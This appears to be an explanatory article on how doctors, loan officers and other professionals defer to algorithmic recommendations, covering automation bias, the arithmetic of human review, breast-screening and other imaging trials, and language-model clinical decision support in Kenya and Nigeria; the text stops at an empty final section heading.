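# Algorithmic decision-making in medicine, credit, insurance and finance, and how far professionals defer to it

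## How a recommendation becomes a decision

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of software to make decisions or to prepare them for a person to make. In medicine, software marks suspicious areas on scans and estimates which patients are getting worse. Lenders use it to judge whether an applicant will repay, insurers to set prices and rule on claims, and investment firms to forecast returns and place trades. In many of these settings, a doctor, underwriter, claims reviewer or adviser makes the final decision, and others rely on that person to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers can measure how often the person catches them, but it is easy to do this badly.

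### From data to outcome

In a loan example with invented figures, a bank has records of past borrowers' incomes and debts, and of whether each borrower repaid. A developer first chooses what the software should predict, which *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) calls the target variable. Here it might be three missed payments within two years. The developer labels every past borrower as a defaulter or a non-defaulter by that definition, and a machine-learning program searches the records for attributes that correlate with the label. The resulting set of correlations is the model, which turns a new applicant's data into a score, such as a 7% chance of default.

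A bank turns a default-risk score into a recommendation by setting a threshold above which it declines applicants. The software recommends refusing an applicant with a score of 7% if the threshold is 5%, but approving the same applicant if it is 10%. The bank's choice of threshold depends on how much a default costs compared with the interest lost by turning away a good customer. A loan officer then sees the recommendation on screen, reads the file, perhaps asks for a payslip, and either follows the recommendation or overrides it.

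A bank may wait up to two years to learn whether a borrower repays. If it refuses the loan, nobody learns whether the refusal was a mistake. This is a problem for the bank and a bigger one for researchers studying how loan officers handle wrong advice, because they need to know which advice was wrong.

Even where the outcome is known, a program's accuracy is measured against the label its developer chose. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, using the school's earlier admission decisions as examples. The earlier selectors had apparently been biased against women and people with an immigrant background. The program reproduced that bias and would have looked accurate when measured against their decisions.

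Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguishes fully automatic decisions, such as a spam filter removing messages without anyone looking at them, from partly automatic or assisted ones, such as a bank employee deciding on a loan with the help of a credit assessment. Statutes draw the line in their own ways. A bank can also combine the two by letting software approve the easy cases and sending the rest to a person. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a reviewer without the time, context or skill to judge a case may simply "rubber stamp" what the computer prepared, so that a formally assisted decision has the same result as a fully automatic one.

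### Deference, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Deference means following a recommendation without a check that could have changed the decision. It describes how the person decided, regardless of whether the decision was good, so someone who defers to a correct recommendation still gets a correct result.

Automation bias leads to deference. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the 1990s, distinguishes two errors that this bias produces. A person commits an error of commission by acting on wrong advice, either without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it.

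Skitka measured both in a simulated flying task. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong directive on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did. Those with the aid still missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%.

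The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the group without it. Automation bias can therefore be strong even when software improves overall performance, and finding it doesn't by itself show that the software should be removed.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject automated advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the tendency its name, found that forecasters often preferred a human forecaster to a more accurate statistical one. The preference was strongest after people had watched the algorithm perform, even when they had seen it do better than the human, because the same mistake made them lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person.

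### Two good judges also agree

The easiest figure for organisations to produce is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the final decision matches the recommendation. If a bank's officers match the software in 90% of cases, that does not by itself show that they have stopped using their own judgement.

An officer and a program that never communicate would still agree in 90.5% of yes-or-no decisions if each were right 95% of the time and their errors were unrelated. Both would be right in 90.25% of cases and both wrong in 0.25%. This accounts for the bank's whole figure without either influencing the other. In practice, some cases tend to be hard for both people and software, which raises agreement further.

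The agreement rate can also understate deference. An officer who checks one file in five and accepts the recommendation in the rest defers more than a colleague who checks every file and mostly agrees. But the first officer may override enough recommendations in the checked files to end up with a lower agreement rate.

### When review makes the result worse

People usually justify having a human reviewer by saying that the reviewer will correct the tool's mistakes. Whether review improves the final decisions also depends on how often the reviewer overrides the tool's correct recommendations, which far outnumber its wrong ones.

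Suppose a tool is right in 90% of cases. A professional reviews its recommendations, follows 95% of the right ones, wrongly overrides the other 5%, and corrects 30% of the tool's mistakes. Out of 1,000 cases:

- The tool is right in 900. The professional follows 855 of these and spoils 45.
- The tool is wrong in 100. The professional corrects 30 of these and lets 70 stand.

Together, the professional and the tool are right in 885 of 1,000 cases, or 88.5% (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30). The tool alone would have been right in 90%.

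The professional wrongly overrides 45 correct recommendations, and the tool makes 100 mistakes, so review helps only if the professional corrects more than 45% of those mistakes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that the professional and the tool together are more accurate than the tool alone exactly when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones. If the tool is right in a share *a* of cases and the professional rejects a share *r* of its correct recommendations, the professional must correct more than a share *r* × *a* / (1 − *a*) of its mistakes for review to help.

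| Tool is right in | Mistakes the professional must correct, if rejecting 1% of right advice | The same, if rejecting 5% of right advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | more than 2.3% | more than 11.7% |
| 80% | more than 4% | more than 20% |
| 90% | more than 9% | more than 45% |
| 95% | more than 19% | more than 95% |
| 99% | more than 99% | impossible |

The share of recommendations a reviewer must follow to outperform a tool rises steeply as the tool becomes more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when a tool is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who follows less than 80% of its recommendations cannot be more accurate than the tool, however well they choose which ones to override.

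The professional in the example is six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, yet the pair is still less accurate than the tool alone. Right recommendations outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so even a small rate of needless overrides introduces more errors than the professional corrects. Someone who overrode just as often but at random would bring the pair's accuracy down to 84%. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that, on average, a reviewer who can't tell right advice from wrong never improves on a tool that is better than chance.

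Something close to this happened in a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, which Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed. The tool was right in about 67% of cases. In one version of the experiment, people followed it 86% of the time and ended up right in 61.5% of cases. The published shares imply that they rejected about 15% of the right advice and corrected about 13% of the wrong advice, so whether they overrode the tool had little to do with whether it was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone.

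The 45% figure rests on several assumptions, and some of them matter a lot:

- The decision has two options, so that overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. With three or more options a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another, which raises the bar.
- All errors cost the same. In the example the professional makes 30 corrections and 45 new mistakes, so review pays for itself if an average mistake that they correct is more than 1.5 times as costly as an average mistake that they introduce. For a reviewer who mainly catches disasters this is an easy test to pass.
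- The alternative to review is the tool alone. If the real alternative is the professional alone, and the professional alone would be right in 80% of cases, then 88.5% is a large improvement.
- The professional's two rates stay put when the tool changes. They may not: Schoeffer and colleagues point to evidence from Dunning and colleagues (2024) that people over-rely on strong tools and under-rely on weak ones. If so, correction gets rarer just as the break-even point rises.

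### What a study of deference has to measure

In the example, two rates depend on the professional, who accepts 70% of the wrong advice and rejects 5% of the right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) call the first over-reliance and the second under-reliance in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies.

Neither the agreement rate nor the final accuracy alone shows how often a professional rejects right advice or corrects wrong advice. The professional in the example agrees with the tool in 92.5% of cases, but an agreement rate of 92.5% is consistent with a final accuracy anywhere from 82.5% to 97.5%, depending on which recommendations the professional overrides. A second reviewer who rejects 2% of the right advice and corrects only 3% of the wrong advice has the same final accuracy as the first, 88.5%. For yes-or-no decisions, readers can calculate both rates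 if researchers publish the tool's accuracy, the agreement rate and the final accuracy.

Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge used-car prices with a tool that was right in 75% of trials. Some participants also saw two separate assessments, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the tool more, even though the experimenters had designed the trials so that agreement was unrelated to whether the tool was right. When a tool is usually right, following it more can raise people's accuracy without making them better at spotting its errors.

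To measure how often people accept wrong advice, researchers need enough wrong advice to study, and a good tool produces little of it. A tool that is right 90% of the time makes only about 30 mistakes in 300 cases. Researchers therefore often run deliberate-error experiments, in which they make some recommendations wrong on purpose. This gives them enough mistakes to count, and they know for certain which ones they are. But planted errors may be more frequent than real ones, or easier to spot.

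A professional who accepts wrong advice has also not necessarily deferred to it, since they might have made the same mistake unaided. Skitka's control group, which had no aid, showed how many of the unflagged events people miss on their own, but it provided no such comparison for wrong directives because it received none. The more common method is to record the person's own judgement, show them the advice, and then record their final decision; 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did this. When the first judgement already matches the advice, the final decision reveals little about the advice's influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the remaining cases into four outcomes: a person who was right at first either keeps their answer against wrong advice or abandons it, and a person who was wrong at first either accepts the right advice or rejects it.

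Asking people for a judgement before they see the advice changes the behaviour under study. In Schoeffer and colleagues' reanalysis of a 2022 experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, people who had to commit to a judgement first followed the tool less and were less accurate than people who saw the advice straight away, as people do in many workplaces. Neither method shows whether people checked the recommendation. Unless researchers also record what evidence people opened, a reviewer who studied the file and was persuaded by a wrong recommendation counts the same as one who accepted it without reading the file.

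In small studies, a reviewer can also outperform a tool by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if a tool gets seven of ten recommendations right, a reviewer who follows seven of the ten without being able to tell the right ones from the wrong ones will be more accurate than the tool 18.3% of the time.

A more serious limitation for anyone interested in doctors or underwriters is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed were lay people or crowd workers, often doing tasks unrelated to anything they knew about. Experienced professionals have more knowledge to help them catch a wrong recommendation, but also more confidence to reject a right one, so it is hard to guess from these studies how often either would happen in a hospital or a bank.

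## Reading medical images

Most experiments on deference use lay people, but researchers in medical imaging have tested radiologists and pathologists on tasks from their own work. The results seem to conflict. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found more breast cancers and needed far fewer readings. But in an experiment with 27 radiologists, those who saw wrong advice usually gave a wrong answer.

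### From a scan to a suspicion score

An image model is usually a convolutional neural network, a program that passes many small filters over a picture. The first filters respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones respond to combinations, such as a mass with spikes. Developers train the network on scans whose diagnosis they already know. The network gives each scan a score, and a training program compares the score with the known diagnosis and adjusts the filters slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network gives high scores to new scans that resemble the cancers in its training data.

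The Swedish trial used a commercial program called Transpara. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that its developers trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from more than ten countries, including over 10,000 cancers, with labels based on biopsies. Some of the labels marked cancers that were visible on earlier scans but that radiologists had missed. Unlike the medical school's admissions program, which copied past selectors, a program that learns from biopsies can pick up cancers that radiologists tend to overlook.

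Transpara gives each suspicious spot a raw score of up to 98. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* describes how it then converts the highest of these into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination. About a tenth of examinations should get each score, so a 10 means that an examination is among the most suspicious tenth. Most women who get a 10 are healthy. In the first 80,000 women of the trial, half of whom had AI-supported screening, radiologists found cancer in one of every 14 women with a score of 10. They found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000.

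### Three ways to use the score

In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. Two radiologists then discuss the doubtful cases and decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes three places where software can fit into this process.

Software can replace one of the two radiologists who read a mammogram. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI program read the same mammograms without seeing each other's results, so Dembrower and Strand (2023) could compare different combinations of readers. The trade publication AuntMinnie reported that one radiologist plus the program performed about as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false alarms. Radiologists in this arrangement can't see the program's result while reading, so they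 can defer to it only later, when they discuss the flagged cases.

Software can also sort scans by risk, so that radiologists spend more of their time on the suspicious ones. Knowing how the software sorted a scan may shift a radiologist's judgement before they open it.

The most direct use of an algorithm is to mark suspicious findings on the image while the radiologist reads it. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a test in which this kind of support raised readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) from 83% to 86% and their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) from 77% to 79%.

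These uses are already part of routine care. Transpara has US Food and Drug Administration clearance and the European CE mark. Many Swedish regions and other parts of Europe have started using AI in mammography screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI both to sort mammograms and to mark them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading, and included all but 19 in the analysis. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read for.

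In the AI group, the score determined how many people read the scan:

- One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9.
- Two radiologists read scans with a score of 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
- The most suspicious 1% carried an extra flag. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scans with scores of 8 to 10, the program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists had to read the scan without the marks first and then turn them on.

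| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| The same, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

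Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the AI group needed 44.2% fewer readings. Nobody measured the hours saved, but Lång and colleagues estimate that, at 50 scans an hour, the reduction saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women.

The main test was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between a clear screening result and the next round. Radiologists missed some of these cancers on the scan, and others have grown since. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the lighter workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026) that the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening narrowly passed the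 test, because the top of that interval was just under the 20% limit.

The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance (p = 0.41). In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Lång nevertheless said that earlier detection "led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers diagnosed in between screenings". There were fewer of these cancers with AI support, but the counts are too small to establish that earlier detection was the reason.

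The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but it needs careful reading. Sensitivity here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other. Because assignment was random, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, but the AI group ended up with 65 more diagnoses. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, and only 11 fewer appeared afterwards.

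Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Some would have been found in that round or later, perhaps when they were harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case the diagnosis led only to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mostly small and invasive, and that the least aggressive type of early, non-invasive cancer did not increase, which is reassuring. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

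### What MASAI leaves open about deference

MASAI is good evidence that this way of organising screening is safe, at least at one reading centre with one brand of mammography machine, one AI program and mostly experienced radiologists. It can't show how far any one radiologist deferred to the AI, because the two groups differed in several ways, including how many people read each scan and what they knew about its risk. Each scan also went through only one of the two processes, so nobody knows what the same radiologist would have decided without the score.

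Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, and write that the design was meant "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected that radiologists who knew the risk would recall fewer healthy women from the low-risk group and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group. This may have worked, as MASAI found 29% more cancers, whereas ScreenTrustCAD and a similar Hungarian study found 4–5% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from letting radiologists see the scores and marks while reading, although the studies also used different software.

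The radiologists did not follow every flag. Among the first 80,000 women, 490 had the extra flag. Radiologists were instructed to recall all but the obvious false positives, but they recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer.

It is harder to tell whether radiologists trusted low scores too much. Lång and colleagues take the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that automation bias did no harm, but that rate only reflects unnecessary recalls. A radiologist who trusts a wrongly low score misses a cancer, which may later appear among the interval cancers, alongside others the radiologist would have missed anyway. Lång and colleagues also warn that evidence that AI is safe could lead radiologists to rely on it too much over time.

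### When researchers choose the mistakes

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in Germany that tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They believed that an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

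| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The experience figures come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, and the last column is calculated from the mix of 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. The suggestions were right 70% of the time, and only the very experienced group did better, by a small margin. All three groups gave a wrong answer in about a fifth of the cases where the suggestion was right.

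The experiment had no round without AI, so it can't show how many of the wrong answers the radiologists would have given anyway. Still, a fall from about 80% to 20% is very large, and when the AI's advice was too high, inexperienced readers shifted their ratings towards it more than the other groups did. A wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since the radiologist may only have rated a harmless finding as slightly more suspicious than it was.

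Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, included the missing comparison with unaided reading. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. They read every scan both with and without a commercial AI program, at least four weeks apart. The researchers used real errors, picking ten scans on which the program had raised a false alarm in ordinary use.

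The AI's false alarms swayed the three least experienced readers. They rated the spots with false alarms as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven with it. They also recommended more follow-up MRI scans for these spots, 21 compared with nine without AI. The three most experienced readers rated the spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Three people are too few to show that false alarms don't sway experts in general, and the experts in Dratsch and colleagues' study did much worse.

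The same inexperienced readers also benefited the most. They found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with AI. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although in such a small sample the drop could be due to chance. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses something, but a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gives some idea. Three breast radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and read them again six weeks later with AI scores and marks. Their specificity rose from 67% to 86%, but sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it, and caught 16 they had missed the first time.

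In that study, individual readers dropped a suspicion 168 times after seeing the AI's result and raised a new one only six times. They were right to drop it in 111 cases, but in the other 57 the AI's reassurance led them to dismiss a real cancer they had already noticed.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 28 pathology experts. They estimated the share of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then with AI at least two weeks later, with a ten-second limit on half the images. Laboratories need this estimate because some genetic tests only work on samples with enough tumour DNA. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25% cutoff as the true value.

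Among 560 estimates made with AI, the experts moved to the AI's side of the cutoff 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%. But in many of the 560 estimates the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate must be higher among the cases where the AI could have misled the expert in this way. On the other hand, no group did the task twice without AI, so some of the switches may be ordinary variation between two estimates made weeks apart.

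The time limit did not make harmful switches more common, with 19 in each condition, but it seems to have made them worse. The average distance from the true value in these cases was 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without.

### How far the experiments carry over

Wrong advice is much rarer in practice than in these studies. Dratsch and colleagues gave readers wrong advice in three of every ten test cases. In MASAI, radiologists found about one cancer in every 5,000 scans scored 1 to 7, and most of them read at least 5,000 scans a year. A radiologist who read only scans with those scores would find about one cancer a year. A researcher might have to watch that radiologist for more than a decade to see how they handle 12 wrongly low scores, as many errors as Dratsch and colleagues used.

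How common something is affects how people look for it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used mammograms from an ordinary screening programme, where the original radiologists had caught 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. When half the scans showed cancer, the study's radiologists, working without AI, caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to flag it.

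Frequent AI errors could have a similar effect. Readers who notice several mistakes may start checking more carefully, so the experiments may understate deference in daily work. They could also overstate it, because no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and because Dratsch's and Kim's teams both began by showing readers only correct examples from the AI, which encouraged trust.

Simulated advice adds another problem, because researchers may choose errors that a real program would not make. The false alarms in the aneurysm study were realistic, because the program had mistaken normal features, such as loops in a blood vessel, for aneurysms, but the mix was still artificial. Kim and colleagues cite figures for aneurysm software with a sensitivity of 91.2% and a specificity of 83.5%, in a population where 2% of people have an aneurysm. Out of 1,000 scans, such a program would correctly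 flag about 18 and wrongly flag about 162, so only one flag in ten would be correct. Radiologists who see that many false alarms may learn to dismiss flags, including correct ones.

For these reasons, neither the 19.8% nor the 7% is a reliable estimate of how often doctors give in to wrong advice in a hospital. But the experiments show that wrong advice can lead trained professionals to abandon a correct judgement, and that the least experienced are most at risk.

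### Better on average, worse on the mistakes

Like the automated aid in Skitka's flying task, a program can improve a radiologist's overall results and still make them worse in the cases it gets wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced readers were right in about 80% of cases when the software's advice was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The study had no readings without AI, but suppose these readers would have been right in 70% of cases on their own, whether or not the software's advice would have been right. Then right advice raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 50.

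In this example, right advice raises the radiologist's accuracy by ten percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 50, so the software helps as long as it is wrong in fewer than one case in six. If it is wrong in 30% of cases, the radiologist's accuracy falls to 62%. If it is wrong in 5%, their accuracy rises to 77%, even though they handle wrong advice just as badly.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' data show both effects in the same readers. With AI, the radiologists read 80% of the scans correctly, up from 74% without it, because they cleared 71 more healthy women. They also missed 23 more cancers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to recall a healthy woman, and on the ratio of healthy women to women with cancer, which is far higher in real screening than in the study.

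In Rosbach and colleagues' study, the average error in experts' estimates fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But when experts followed the AI across the 25% cutoff, which decides whether a laboratory can rely on a genetic test, they moved from the correct side to the wrong side more often than the reverse.

Some women in the MASAI trial may have been harmed in this way too. The 76 additional cancers are a net figure, so some women in the AI group may have had cancers that double reading would have caught. These may include invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Radiologists found 31 of them with AI and 40 without, although the difference may be due to chance.

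### Skill without the software

Deference is a problem while the software is running, but regular use might also make doctors worse when it is off. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the live video. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, this raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

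Budzyń, Romańczyk, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors had become used to having it. The adenoma detection rate in these examinations fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6.0 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher. In a model that also included the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after AI was introduced.

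The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the periods. The doctors may have had more work, or the patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused a loss of skill. Sánchez considers the finding a signal that needs further testing, because it comes from a single before-and-after study.

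Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less watchful rather than less skilled, because they were used to the software pointing things out. Their detection rate might then recover quickly once they worked without it. A lasting loss of skill would be more serious, because it would harm patients whenever the software was unavailable and leave doctors less able to notice what the software had missed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to assign doctors at random to work with or without AI for some months, then test both groups repeatedly without it.

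## Diagnostic advice from language models

A language model can respond to almost anything a doctor types and can comment on a whole consultation, from the first complaint to the prescription, while an image program such as Transpara is limited to one question about one kind of image. The language model's advice is harder to test because it does not come as a single score that can be compared with a biopsy. Researchers have tried language models in experiments with doctors and in working clinics in Kenya and Nigeria. Clinicians often changed their plans after seeing the advice, and reviewers who read their notes usually thought the care had improved, but the evidence that patients did better is much weaker.

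### From a patient's notes to advice

Developers build a language model by training a program on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The program calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers then train it further to respond usefully to questions and instructions. The model learns medical associations, such as that fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis, from its training text rather than from rules that someone wrote in.

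A clinic adapts a general model by writing a prompt, which is a set of instructions that its software sends with the patient's notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) published the prompt they used at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. They instruct the model to give a health worker the feedback an attending physician would. They also list the seven tests the clinics can run, rule out imaging, and set rules for common diseases, such as treating malaria only after a positive test. In a sample response about a patient with a leg joint problem and a blood pressure of 163/107, the advice was to measure the pressure again, examine the joint, and reconsider naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure.

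A fixed risk score always gives the same result for the same findings. The HEART score for chest pain adds up points for findings such as changes on an electrocardiogram (ECG) and places the patient in a risk category, and researchers can count how many patients in each category later had a heart attack. A language model's answer to the same case can vary with the wording of the prompt, with the developer's updates, and by chance. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same chest-pain case. Until August 2023 it consistently suggested the same answers. In May 2024 it sometimes recommended a stress test within two to three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department. An accuracy figure for a language model therefore applies to one version used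 with one prompt.

The model also has only what someone has written down. GPT-4 could read only text when Goh and colleagues ran their experiment, so they described the ECG to it in words. Their description spelled out a subtle change that many of the doctors may have missed on the tracing itself. In a clinic, the usual problem is missing information, because the model can't take a symptom into account if the clinician doesn't ask about it or record it.

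### Asking for advice and being checked

With some tools, the doctor decides when and what to ask. Goh and colleagues logged doctors' questions. Some doctors pasted in the whole case, while others asked about guidelines, compared drugs, or wanted to confirm something they already believed. The weakness of this arrangement is that a doctor who is confident and wrong may never ask.

Other tools read the notes in the background and raise alerts unprompted. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried both designs. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship but are not physicians. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe a first version, launched in 2024, that gave feedback when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits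 and often did not act on correct advice.

Penda's second version, AI Consult, sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medication. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
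- Red means a safety-critical problem. It appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge, though they can then leave the plan as it is.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate and suggested checking his heart. Njeri listened, heard a sound that can indicate a heart defect, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Njeri examined the child before acting on the alert, so this was not deference.

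A background tool may encourage errors of omission, since people who expect alerts can take silence as approval, as many of Skitka's students did. Penda added the green tick because clinicians without it kept waiting in case an alert was coming. But a green tick did not guarantee that the diagnosis or treatment was right. Physicians who later rated a sample of the notes found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the final colour for diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the final colour for treatment was green. These rates are rough because the raters often disagreed.

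### How many doctors use it

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) questioned 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Of the 1,342 who answered the question on AI use, 72% said they used at least one of 17 listed applications at work, and 9% weren't sure which ones their practice had. The survey's headline figure of 81% for AI use at work covers "awareness or use".

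| Use of AI in practice | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

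Most of these uses are paperwork, and only 17% of physicians reported using AI to help with diagnosis. Some of them may have meant image software. But doctors who read a summary of the standard of care before prescribing, or accept a drafted care plan, are also getting clinical advice. The survey therefore can't show how many physicians let a language model influence their decisions. It also relies on self-reports from volunteers. The respondents ranked clear liability rules first among the regulatory changes that would make them more likely to adopt AI.

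OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026 and offers it free to verified US medical professionals. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026), OpenAI said that physician advisers had reviewed 6,924 conversations before the launch and rated 99.6% of the answers safe and accurate. This is OpenAI's figure for its own product, and it does not measure how many doctors act on the answers or what happens to patients.

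### When the advice is right

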